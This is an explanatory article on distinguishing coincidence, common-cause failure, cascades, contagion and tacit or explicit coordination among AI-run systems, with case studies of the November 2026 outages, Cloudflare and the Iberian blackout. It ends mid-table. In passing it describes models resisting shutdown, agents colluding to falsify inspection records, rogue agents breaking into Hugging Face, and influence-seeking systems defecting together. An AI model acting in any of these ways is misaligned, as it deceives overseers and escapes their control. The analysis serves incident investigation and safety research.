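# When many AI-run systems fail at once: telling one malfunction from coordinated behaviour

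## What could explain many AI-run systems failing at the same time?

Companies and public bodies now run many services through AI agents, which are AI models that complete tasks by taking a series of actions with software tools. Each running copy of a model is an instance, and all instances of a model share the same training and the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. When several such systems fail within minutes or hours of each other, investigators have to find out whether anything connects the failures and, if so, what. Reliability engineers in the power, oil and nuclear industries have had terms for such failures for decades. Those terms cover broken equipment well, but not equipment that may have coordinated its actions.

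Suppose an electricity utility in Ohio uses an AI dispatch system to decide how power flows across its lines and where its repair crews go. At 2:10 on a weekday afternoon, the system stops issuing instructions. By 2:19, the dispatch systems of eleven other utilities in nine states have stopped too. The twelve companies have different owners. Eight run their systems on the same AI model, five exchange load forecasts automatically, and all twelve use the same public weather feed. According to the logs, every system halted in an orderly way rather than crashing.

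### Seven explanations

The stoppages may be a coincidence, meaning that they happened close together but had separate causes, such as a lapsed licence at one utility and an overheated server at another. Twelve unrelated stoppages in nine minutes would be hard to believe, although separate faults did look like one event in the US outages of November 2026.

In a common-cause failure, several systems fail because of something they share, such as a model, an update, a supplier or a trigger, and not because one failure causes another. The ISO definition under *Common Cause Failure* in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, covers failures that have the same direct cause, occur within a relatively short time and are "not consequences of each other". For digital control systems in nuclear plants, the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, splits the cause into a systematic fault and a specific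 event that triggers it. Among the utilities, the fault might be a flaw in how the shared model reads a malformed storm warning, and the trigger would be the warning. That would explain eight of the stoppages but not the other four.

Twelve systems halting in the same way does not prove that they share a cause. ISO has a separate term, common-mode failure, for items that fail in the same way, and according to a note in the IADC Lexicon's *Common Mode Failures*, the causes may differ. However, *Common Cause Failure* in CIPedia, an online glossary of infrastructure protection, treats "common-mode failure" and "common-cause failure" as synonyms.

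A cascading failure starts in one system and causes failures in others that depend on it or take over its load. CIPedia's *Cascading Failure* quotes the definition from NERC, the reliability body for the North American grid, of cascading as an "uncontrolled successive loss of system elements" that an incident at any location can trigger. *Item C-13*, from the US nuclear regulator (NRC), lists sequential failures from a domino effect separately from simultaneous failures due to a single fault. If the Ohio system stops publishing load forecasts and its neighbours fail because they cannot run without those forecasts, the event is a cascade.

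Contagion occurs when one agent passes a behaviour, belief or instruction to another, which then acts on it. The Ohio agent might wrongly conclude that someone has tampered with its meters, halt as a precaution and post a warning to the forecast exchange. An agent at a second utility reads the warning, halts and repeats it, although nothing at that utility has broken. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this mechanism, in which a receiving agent accepts an erroneous output as valid input, but classes it under "cascading reliability failures", so the word "cascade" in the AI literature often means contagion. Contagion also includes herding, in which agents copy one another until many follow the same pattern. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists herding as a different risk from tacit collusion.

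Agents that share a foundation model can fail together through a common cause or through contagion. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) raises two questions about such a fleet, whether its failures are correlated and whether a compromise in one agent spreads to the rest. A fleet can have either weakness without the other, so knowing that the agents share a model is not enough to tell which explanation applies.

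Tacit coordination means that agents fit their actions to one another's without exchanging messages. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2017) warned that algorithms could replace explicit collusion between companies with tacit coordination. Suppose each utility scores its dispatch agent against those of its neighbours, so that halting barely lowers an agent's score if the others halt too. An agent that detects its neighbours' withdrawal from the state of the grid, and withdraws because of it, is coordinating tacitly. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents with overlapping training data and similar foundation models may also converge on similar strategies without collaborating. If each agent would have chosen that strategy with the others absent, their behaviour has a common cause rather than being tacit coordination.

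In explicit coordination, the agents also exchange messages. They agree to stop at 2:10, or when some condition is met, through a channel that their operators may or may not know about. Either kind of coordination becomes collusion when it runs against the interests of third parties or the people the agents work for. Twelve agents that agree to halt to save a transformer would be coordinating, but not colluding.

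Finally, a human attacker may have stopped all twelve, perhaps with a stolen vendor password. This resembles a common cause because the failures have one origin and don't require links between the systems. But an attacker could also knock out one system and let the failure cascade, or plant the false warning that agents then pass on. Knowing that an attacker started the event therefore doesn't show how it spread.

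In the last column of the table, a system "takes account" of the others if its action depends on what it observes, receives or predicts about their actions. This is a claim about cause and effect and doesn't require a view on whether the system has thoughts.

| Explanation | Origins | Channel between the failing systems | Does any system take account of the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | As many as there are separate causes | None | No |
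| Common cause | One shared fault or trigger | None; each connects to the shared thing | No |
| Cascade | One failed system | Dependence, or load that shifts to the survivors | No |
| Contagion | Usually one agent | Messages, shared files or visible behaviour | Partly: each acts on what it picks up |
| Tacit coordination | Several agents | No messages; observation or prediction | Yes |
| Explicit coordination | Several agents | Messages | Yes |
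| Human attacker | One person or group | None needed; the attacker reaches each system | Not necessarily; the attacker does |

### Origin and extent

The common question of whether such an event is local or global combines two questions: how many origins it had, and how far its effects reached. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar distinction for much larger disasters. They argue that an initiating failure and its propagation each need their own explanation, and that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway.

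A single fault can stop AI systems worldwide. If a security certificate expires at one model provider, for example, every agent that depends on that provider can stop. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers might cover AI losses, classes dependence on a handful of foundation-model providers as a single point of failure. It also suggests that the damage would be less than this concentration implies, because most application developers keep live backups with other providers. Those backups help during a provider outage, but they help much less when the trigger is a weather feed that the backup model also uses.

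Coordination can also be confined to one building. Three maintenance agents in the Ohio control room might use the notes field of a ticketing system to agree to mark skipped inspections as done. That would be explicit coordination, and probably collusion, with effects limited to that site. When a failure looks small, responders can misjudge its origin. Those handling the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 at first treated coordination by about 1,200 agents as a local problem. The nine states on the utilities' map also show only how far the failures spread, which any of the explanations in the table could account for.

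### One system or many

Coincidence, common cause and cascade need neither a rogue system nor joint action, so a choice between "one rogue system" and "many systems acting together" leaves out most of the explanations in the table. Explanations can also combine. For example, a shared flaw might stop eight utilities while the extra load brings down the other four. Agents can also respond to one another without acting together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a taxonomy of what can go wrong between agents, distinguishes collusion from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and from conflict between agents with different goals. Miscoordination could black out a region if twelve dispatch agents, all trying to keep the power on, each held back power because they predicted that a neighbour would supply it.

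The choice is also flawed because "one" and "many" depend on what is being counted. Philosophers have met this problem when asking which part of a language model, if any, could be a mind. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews four candidates: the model itself, defined by its architecture and weights; the physical instance, which is particular hardware running the model; the virtual instance, which is the model running through one conversation, whatever the hardware; and the thread, which is a series of virtual instances that carry on the same conversation in turn. Hardware is a poor unit because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip serves many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance of the four, add two candidates based on the persona a model adopts, and accept that there may be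 no clearly correct answer.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) discuss how the law should count AI agents. They imagine a Claude agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and a swarm that ends up using a defence contractor's network without authorisation. To decide whether this is one agent or seventeen, they propose treating entities that pursue one coherent set of goals as one agent. They support this with the example of twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty misbehaves and doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna deters nobody, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as either gets her way, the law has to treat them as one, because one will gladly take the punishment while the other carries on.

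The rule is sensible but hard to apply in the hours after an outage. Arbel and colleagues concede that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one, and that nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its weights. They cite experiments by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt said the machine hosted their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies, but the models could also have resisted more because the prompt made shutdown sound more serious.

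People who agree on the facts can therefore still count a thousand instances of one model as either one system or a thousand. *Paths to failure*, which grew out of a 2023 AI Safety Camp project, counts any number of AIs as a "single AI" if they optimise for the same utility function, meaning the same ranking of outcomes. A thousand copies with one goal would then be one rogue system, although an engineer counting running processes would see a thousand systems acting together. The agents at the eight utilities that share a model are one system if counted by weights and eight if counted by instance. Counted by goals, they could be either, depending on whether their common training or their separate employers' instructions governed what they did that afternoon. It is safer to report the number of models, instances and employers separately than to argue over a single total.

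### From the single rogue AI to correlated failure

The idea of a single rogue machine is much older than AI agents. Paul Christiano (2019), a researcher known for work on training AI from human feedback, began his essay *What failure looks like* by describing this stereotype, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity. He thought failure would probably not look like this, though he expected something closer to it if AI progress were fast enough.

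One alternative Christiano proposed was a "correlated automation failure". Training rewards good performance, and performing well is also a good strategy for a system that seeks influence, so training may produce such systems without anyone intending it. They behave usefully as long as that helps them gain influence. Then, during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, a few automated systems malfunction in response to a local shock. Their failure enlarges the disturbance, which pushes other systems further from the conditions they were trained for, and those fail too. Frightened people make mistakes that add to the damage. No system has to plan this sequence. Christiano added that the immediate consequences might be hard to distinguish from those of conflict or the breakdown of any other complex, brittle system.

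In the table's terms, this is a cascade on top of a common cause, though the cause is not an innocent fault. Christiano's influence-seeking systems stop behaving as intended because their incentives change once people can no longer recover. In the comments on the essay, readers disputed whether that could happen without coordination. Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so have reason to police one another. He wrote that the world might not recover from a simultaneous coup by every national leader either, but that this hardly makes such a coup likely unless the leaders can coordinate. Wei Dai replied that in China's warlord era, many military commanders became warlords without especially strong coordination. The example shows that mass defection doesn't require a conspiracy, but the commanders could watch each other's moves over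 months and years, so their case is closer to tacit coordination than to a common cause.

Each explanation calls for a different response, and the wrong one can make things worse. Coincident faults need twelve separate repairs. If the shared model is at fault, the utilities should switch to another and warn everyone else who uses it. After a cascade, they have to restore each system after the ones it depends on. Neither measure stops contagion, because a replacement agent will read the same false warning in the forecast exchange and halt again. Cutting the links between agents interrupts explicit coordination but may leave tacit coordination intact, since the agents can still observe the grid. An attacker with a stolen password will return after every restart until someone revokes the password. And if the utilities assume an attack and disconnect from one another when the cause was a bad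 storm warning, they lose the forecasts, and perhaps the spare power, that would have helped them through the afternoon.

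## Could it be coincidence?

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft, the US air traffic control network, the country's largest bank, a major airline and several other large organisations had serious computer failures. Many people suspected a single cause. Operators and investigators have so far found a separate, fairly ordinary cause for every failure except the one at United Airlines, which gave no root cause.

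### The outages of 12–17 November

The first outage began at 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November, when people around the world lost access to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that it lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and caused problems in more than 70 countries. The outage disrupted hundreds of hospitals, GP practices and community services in Britain's NHS, and the Anderson Economic Group estimated the losses at about $7 billion.

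Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, traces the failure to a hidden defect in the Windows software on its gateway servers, the machines that pass users' traffic to email and other services. Microsoft had introduced the defect in July, in a fix written for those servers. Under heavy load, tasks queued for a shared resource until the server stopped responding. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, load tests missed the problem because Microsoft's labs concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores.

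Three conditions exposed it. Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was out of service, traffic from Teams had moved onto the same gateway about 15 hours earlier, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says its servers would normally have coped with all three together. It has given two explanations for the missing capacity. Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge of the affected products, first attributed it to an unrelated problem from the day before, while the final report attributes it to planned maintenance.

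The failure then spread through a system that normally prevents outages. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* quotes a post in which Lamanna explained that Microsoft's traffic management automatically sends users of a failed server to a healthy one. Each failure therefore left the same load on fewer servers, which caused more of them to hit the same defect. Within Microsoft, the outage combined a common cause (the defect) with a cascade (the redirected traffic). In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers had stopped responding, though El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives that figure for North America only. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the damage, but they failed because of a separate issue that Lamanna did not describe. Engineers took until 19:20 UTC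 to work out that the problem was a shortage of servers, not a surge of traffic. Restarted servers collapsed again under the waiting traffic, so the engineers had to take them out of service in batches and patch them before putting them back.

On Friday 13 November, at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radar and radio signals became unreliable at regional control centres run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). At about 3:54 p.m. the agency ordered departing aircraft across the country to stay on the ground, and it lifted the order at 8:15 p.m. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the instability affected 17 of the 22 centres and that operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop.

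FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress the agency's preliminary findings on 1 December, as reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. According to him, a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. The technician came back on 13 November, not knowing that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was stopping the router from configuring itself. He forced the installation through, and a flood of messages went out over a backup copper line. Older equipment on the network, which was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, became unstable. A router that L3Harris had installed in Amarillo, Texas, three weeks earlier also malfunctioned.

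L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent move from copper to fibre. The company said it had asked the manufacturer for a software change, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router maker Juniper, denied receiving a request, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). The exact mechanism is still in dispute, but both accounts start with the same upgrade work.

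Also on Friday, customers of Workday, which runs payroll and personnel systems for about 11,500 organisations, could not log in. The company had been testing its disaster recovery site, a standby copy of its systems, when software there connected to live databases. Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* reports that Workday then shut customers out while it checked the data.

JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing transactions from morning until evening on Monday 16 November. The bank blamed a software bug, and an FBI official cited in Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* traced it to a software release from earlier that day. Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and other banks complained too. But a Chase spokesperson quoted in Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers* said other banks slowed down only in their transactions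 with Chase.

Shortly before 5 p.m. Eastern time on the same day, United Airlines lost the system that gives pilots the final aircraft weight they need before take-off. The airline restored it after an hour or more. Boston 25 News' *United Airlines resolves brief system outage; flights resume* (2026) reports 811 delays and 28 cancellations by late evening, about a quarter of United's flights for the day.

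The next outages were at the National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple, on Tuesday 17 November. Part of the NSA's internal network went down during what the agency called routine maintenance. In *Tech outage wave reaches US government, Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026), the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributes the outage to patches for a flaw in the programming language PHP that someone had found using AI a month earlier. At Apple, an internal update knocked out iCloud sign-in, Apple Pay and the App Store for several hours.

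### Suspicions and denials

The public began to suspect an attack well before most of these causes were known. Some people in the US and Britain bought generators and emergency supplies. Senator Josh Hawley said that if the outages were a coincidence, it was the greatest in the history of the world. In Jones (2026), *This Is A Cyber Attack. All Day*, the security consultant Rodney Gullatte said he was certain the country was under attack, while Stuart Madnick of MIT thought coincidence possible but would have bet against it. People had also suspected an attack when the FAA grounded flights nationwide in January 2023, but the cause was contract workers deleting critical files by mistake.

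Others suspected AI. The FAA had just begun introducing an AI-enhanced tool called SMART, but its maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied on the day of the ground stop that the tool was responsible, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). Microsoft said its outage was unrelated to a cyberattack or AI. On 14 November Bedford said investigators had "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026).

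Two days later, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on Fox News that the incidents were "unrelated" and that he was 98 per cent certain they were not a cyberattack. He also passed on a theory from an unnamed person in the technology industry that AI programs write and repair code faster than older systems can handle, and that the resulting ripple effect overwhelms those systems. The Hindustan Times headline *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) presents the theory as Mullin's own view. The theory contradicts his claim that the incidents were unrelated, because it would give them a common cause. The findings don't support the theory either, since a human technician forced the router installation in Arkansas and Microsoft ruled out any role for AI tools in its outage.

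A more modest theory about AI is partly plausible. Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, suggested in FOX 5 DC's *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages* that companies now use AI to find flaws in their software, then rush out patches that break things. Clayton's explanation of the NSA outage fits this well. But Microsoft's defect dated from July, the FAA's contractor was replacing an ageing telephone line, and Workday was running a test. Hurried patching could cause more outages across the economy without any two of them being connected.

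Mullin ruled out an attack because nobody had claimed responsibility and officials saw no suspicious traffic or "footprints" of anyone entering or leaving the systems. The lack of a claim is weak evidence. Extortionists have to identify themselves to be paid, but a foreign intelligence service would usually prefer to stay hidden, and a company whose AI agents have caused damage may not know it. For example, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026. OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, did not notice unusual activity until 19 July and went public two days later, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026).

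A lack of suspicious traffic counts for more, as long as investigators checked records that would have shown an intrusion. Mullin did not say which records they checked. An agent or employee with legitimate access could also do harm through commands that look like routine administration.

The specific causes are the best evidence against a coordinated attack, because most of them explain why a system failed when it did. The FAA's network failed when a technician forced a router onto it, and Chase's systems failed on the day of a new release. A single attacker would have had to plant a bug in a Microsoft fix in July and arrange for a bad fibre line and a stubborn technician in Arkansas in November.

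But most of these findings come from the organisations that failed, which have reasons to prefer some explanations to others. The FAA's parent department was asking Congress for $50 billion to replace old equipment, and L3Harris had a contract to protect. Erin Applebaum, a lawyer who represents airline passengers, argued that a congressional committee or an expert third party should oversee the inquiry (Rice, *Analysts Call For Investigation, Audit On US Nationwide Outages*). On 2 December Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy requested an independent investigation of L3Harris's management of the network and an audit of the FAA's oversight. These would check the findings on one of the seven outages.

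### Why unrelated outages cluster

Rajiv Garg, a business professor at Emory University, knew of no public evidence that the outages were linked. He still argued, in FOX 5 Atlanta's *FAA ground stop, bank outages spark concern despite White House denial*, that there had to be a connection, because so many large organisations were very unlikely to have trouble with a patch in the same week. That is true of these particular organisations in that week, but nobody had picked the organisations or the week in advance.

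Suppose a country has 24 major outages a year (a figure assumed for this example), each independent of the others and equally likely to start at any moment. A five-day window then contains an average of μ = 24 × 5 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.329 outages. For events of this kind, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly k outages in the window as e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!, which works out as follows.

| Outages in the five days | Chance |
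|---|---|
| 0 | 0.719811 |
| 1 | 0.236650 |
| 2 | 0.038901 |
| 3 | 0.004263 |
| 4 or more | 0.000375 |

The probability in the last line, about 1 in 2,700, applies to someone who names one window before the year begins, such as 12 to 16 November, and waits to see what happens in it.

But people would have been just as alarmed by four outages in March. To find the chance of a cluster at any time of year, we can check whether at least three more outages begin within five days of each one. From the table, the chance of three or more in five days is 0.004263 + 0.000375, or about 0.0046. Any of the 24 outages could start such a run, so a year contains 24 × 0.0046 ≈ 0.11 runs on average. Some of these overlap, because when five outages fall close together, both the first and the second may start a run. Allowing for the overlaps leaves about 0.093 separate clusters a year, so the chance of at least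 one is 1 − e^(−0.093), or about 9 per cent.

The chance of the same four outages occurring by coincidence is 1 in 2,700 if someone chose the window beforehand, but 1 in 10 if they didn't. It also depends heavily on the assumed number of outages.

| Major outages a year | Four or more in one chosen five-day window | Four or more in some five-day window of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 in 37,000 | 0.7% |
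| 24 | 1 in 2,700 | 9% |
| 48 | 1 in 220 | 62% |

Real outages are also less evenly spread than the formula assumes. Several of the November failures followed staff changes to a system, and staff make most changes on working days. The FAA, for instance, usually had maintenance at remote sites done in the daytime. Concentrating changes in working hours makes clusters of failures somewhat more likely. If AI-driven patching has raised the yearly number of outages, that also makes clusters more common, although the outages within them are still unrelated.

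### Choosing the pattern afterwards

The calculation assumes that people had settled what counted as a major outage before the counting started. In November, people decided which incidents belonged together as they went along. The failures at Microsoft, the FAA, Chase and United all began within about four days and six hours. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) reached six consecutive days of outages by adding Workday, the flight delays left over from Friday, and an hour-long failure of the National Weather Service's website. Jones extended the period to ten days, which added delays at Delta Air Lines and an apparent hack of an FBI database. That article also listed Bank of America, Wells Fargo and US Bank alongside Chase, so a single fault looked like trouble at four banks. CityNews' *Could everything be broken?* (2026) mentioned an overturned cruise ship, drones over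 an air base in Britain and a bomb near an ethanol plant in Ohio as further reasons the week felt strange.

Someone looking for attacks could have listed different events. On 17 November, court websites across California went offline after their supplier detected suspicious activity, and researchers had just found malicious code in web tools made by Optimizely and used by about 200 businesses. Both were real security incidents, but neither had any known connection to the grounded flights or the missing email.

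Each outage added to the cluster makes it look harder to explain by chance, but if minor outages count in November, they have to count for the rest of the year too. If only 24 outages comparable to the seven from Microsoft to Apple happened in a year, the chance of seven starting within some six-day window would be about 1 in 13,000. The chance would rise to 1 in 10 if there were about 78 a year, or three every two weeks. That seems possible if an hour or so of trouble at United qualifies. The Straits Times' *United Airlines says technology outage that delayed departures has been resolved* notes that United had grounded flights over a similar problem in August 2025, as had Alaska Airlines in April 2024. Without a proper count of such failures, though, the arithmetic can only show that Hawley and Garg were too quick to dismiss coincidence. The case that the outages were unrelated depends on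 the causes that investigators found.

### Cloudflare's status page

Engineers with full access to their own systems can also mistake a coincidence for an attack. At about 11:20 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began returning errors to visitors. Its status page, where customers check whether the service is working, also went down, even though it ran on separate infrastructure and did not depend on Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, later wrote that some of the engineers thought an attacker might be targeting both.

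The suspicion was reasonable, because two systems with nothing obvious in common had failed together, and the network kept recovering and then failing again, as it might under repeated waves of attack. But the cause was a change to database permissions, which led Cloudflare's software to put duplicate entries into a file that helps it recognise bots. The file grew too large for the programs that had to read it. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes, but only some of the database servers had received the change, so good and bad files alternated and the errors came and went with them.

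Cloudflare's engineers stopped sending out new files and restored an old one, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30. The company's status page had failed by coincidence. Barely a day after Cloudflare fixed its network, some Microsoft 365 users could no longer work on files with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Windows Report's *Microsoft Investigating Issue Blocking File Actions in Copilot for 365 Users* (2025) noted that Microsoft's status page still listed every service as working.

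## How does one system's failure spread to others?

The November outages seem to have had separate causes, but Microsoft's outage spread within the company because traffic from each failed server moved to servers that were already busy. Failures can also spread when systems lose a service they depend on, or when they treat another system's wrong output as true.

### Load, services and wrong outputs

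When a system fails and its load moves to the surviving systems, the extra load does harm only if they have too little spare capacity. Suppose ten servers share a job equally and each runs at 85 per cent of its capacity. If one fails, the other nine take over its work and run at about 94 per cent, so users notice nothing. If a second fails, the remaining eight would have to run at 106 per cent, which they cannot do. The same two faults would be harmless at night, when each server might be running at half capacity.

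A failure that spreads through lost services follows the dependency graph, a map of which systems rely on which others. In the Ohio example, the utilities that need the missing load forecasts fail first, and then whoever relies on those utilities. The timing depends on what each one has in reserve. A utility that can run for an hour on its last forecast will fail an hour after its neighbours, which makes the failures look less connected than they are.

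One system's wrong output can spread to other systems without stopping any of them. The Ohio system might keep running but forecast only half of the evening's real demand. Its neighbours would then schedule too few power stations, and companies that trade electricity would plan around those schedules. Until the evening, every system would report that it was working normally. This kind of spread is called contagion when AI agents pass on the error.

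### The branching model

A simple model, which epidemiologists also use for infections, shows how much a small change in conditions can matter. Suppose each failure directly causes R further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to R failures in the next round, R × R in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the average total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

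The average incident involves 5 failures at R = 0.8 and 20 at R = 0.95, so raising R by less than a fifth makes it four times as large.

Few incidents are close to the average, however. Suppose the number of failures that each failure causes follows the Poisson formula, used earlier for the odds of a cluster of outages. At R = 0.95, nearly four in ten initial failures cause no others, while about one in 25 leads to a total of 100 or more failures. An operator could see years of small, self-contained faults on a network even though R was close to 1.

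When R is above 1, each round is on average larger than the last and the sum has no limit. The spread can still die out if the first few systems happen not to affect any others. It dies out only if every branch from the first failure does, so the chance of this, q, satisfies q = e^(−R(1−q)). The last column of the table gives 1 − q, the chance that the spread doesn't die out.

| R | Average total failures | Chance that the first failure causes no others | Chance that the spread never dies out |
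|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% | 0% |
| 1.2 | No limit | 30% | 31% |
| 2 | No limit | 14% | 80% |

The model assumes that every failure has the same R, that failures act separately instead of adding up, that there are always more systems to fail, and that nobody intervenes. The ten servers violate the first two assumptions. The first server to fail causes no further failures and the second causes eight, so an engineer who estimated R from a year of single failures would get zero. A low R measured on quiet days is therefore a poor guide to a busy one. But repairs and disconnections can lower R during an incident, and any real spread ends when it runs out of systems.

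### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up an expert panel, which published its final report on 20 March 2026. The panel found a cascade with many contributing factors and no single root cause.

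The immediate problem in Spain was high voltage. Lightly loaded power lines raise the voltage, and generators can hold it down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing any work. Generators also have protection that disconnects them if the voltage gets too high. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. The remaining generators depended on this voltage control, but fewer of them were left to provide it.

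Power Magazine and the press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), give the following sequence, which lasted 84 seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with 928 megawatts |
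| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

The first two large losses were 19 seconds apart, but the third came about one second later. Each was larger than the one before, as expected with R above 1. The losses were driving up the voltage, but so were other changes. Large renewable plants had reduced their output, and with it the reactive power they absorbed, while rooftop solar systems were switching themselves off.

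Earlier fixes had made the grid more fragile. Between 12:03 and 12:22, power twice began to oscillate across the network, and operators in Spain and France calmed the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which raised the voltage. Because the voltage dipped during the oscillations, operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, devices that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, and staff had to switch on the rest by hand, which they couldn't do in time. There was also almost no safety margin, because Spanish rules let the voltage on 400-kilovolt lines reach 435 kilovolts, and some generators only had to stay connected up to that level. Others disconnected at lower voltages because their protection settings were too low.

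The automatic defences worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because they cut off customers when generation falls short, and cutting demand does not lower a high voltage. In the panel's simulations, a larger reserve for absorbing reactive power prevented the cascade. More heavy spinning generators, which resist sudden changes in frequency, did not keep Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. The lines to France disconnected before the collapse could spread much further, and only a small area of southern France lost power, and only for a short time.

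### Reconstructing the order of events

Many people suspected an attack. On 29 April a judge at Spain's National Court opened an inquiry into possible computer sabotage, and the same day the grid operator Red Eléctrica said its preliminary checks had found no intrusion into its control systems. The next day, Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) reported that about 15 gigawatts of generation, 60 per cent of Spain's demand at the time, had disappeared within five seconds, and that the trigger was still uncertain. The later timeline shows that this loss came at the end of a chain. The first large loss in the chain, near Granada, was less than a fortieth of that size. The final loss could easily look like a coordinated strike because it was so large and sudden.

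ENTSO-E (2025) published a preliminary chronology on 9 May, and the figures changed as more data arrived. S&P Global reported an early count of 2,200 megawatts for the three main losses, while the final figures add up to 2,010.

The expert panel started work on 12 May. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, it had 49 members, met 16 times and was led by engineers from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators, which the blackout had not directly affected. The panel established the facts in a report published in October 2025, then turned to the causes. That report drew on more than 300 gigabytes of data from grid operators and electricity producers, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*.

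The record still has gaps. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that the grid operators in Portugal and France supplied their data promptly, but that the panel had more trouble getting data from other companies in Spain. According to passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025'* (2026), the panel could not explain why some generators disconnected before the blackout, because their owners said they had no fault recordings. The panel also struggled to put events in exact order, because many happened almost together and some of the clocks recording them were not synchronised closely enough.

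The events at Granada and Badajoz were 19 seconds apart, so small clock errors would not change their order, but the order of events in the last few seconds is less certain. The unexplained disconnections cannot rule out an attack by themselves, since missing records are not evidence either way. The case against an attack is that rising voltage explains the large losses, and the grid's operating rules and equipment explain why the voltage rose. The panel, which took almost 11 months to reach its final account, recommended that companies practise supplying standardised data within 24 hours of a major event.

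### Errors that pass between AI agents

An AI agent that has accepted a false statement usually keeps working, so its failure is harder to notice than that of an overloaded generator, which disconnects. Researchers often plant such errors to see how far they spread. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

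Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, planted 15 types of fault in three multi-agent systems, running first on GPT-5 and then on DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes software in a pipeline, where each agent builds on the previous agent's work. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and one agent judges each answer and sends back those it finds wrong. In Camel, two agents play the roles of user and assistant and shop on a simulated website. The researchers took the tasks each system could complete without interference and measured how many it could still complete with a fault present.

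| Planted fault | MetaGPT (pipeline) | Table-Critic (checking loop) |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that cannot work | 44–56% | More than 89% |
| Confused roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague instructions from the user | 14% or less | 17–41% |
| "Blind trust" in another agent's work | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Repeated or misdirected messages | More than 93% | Not tested |

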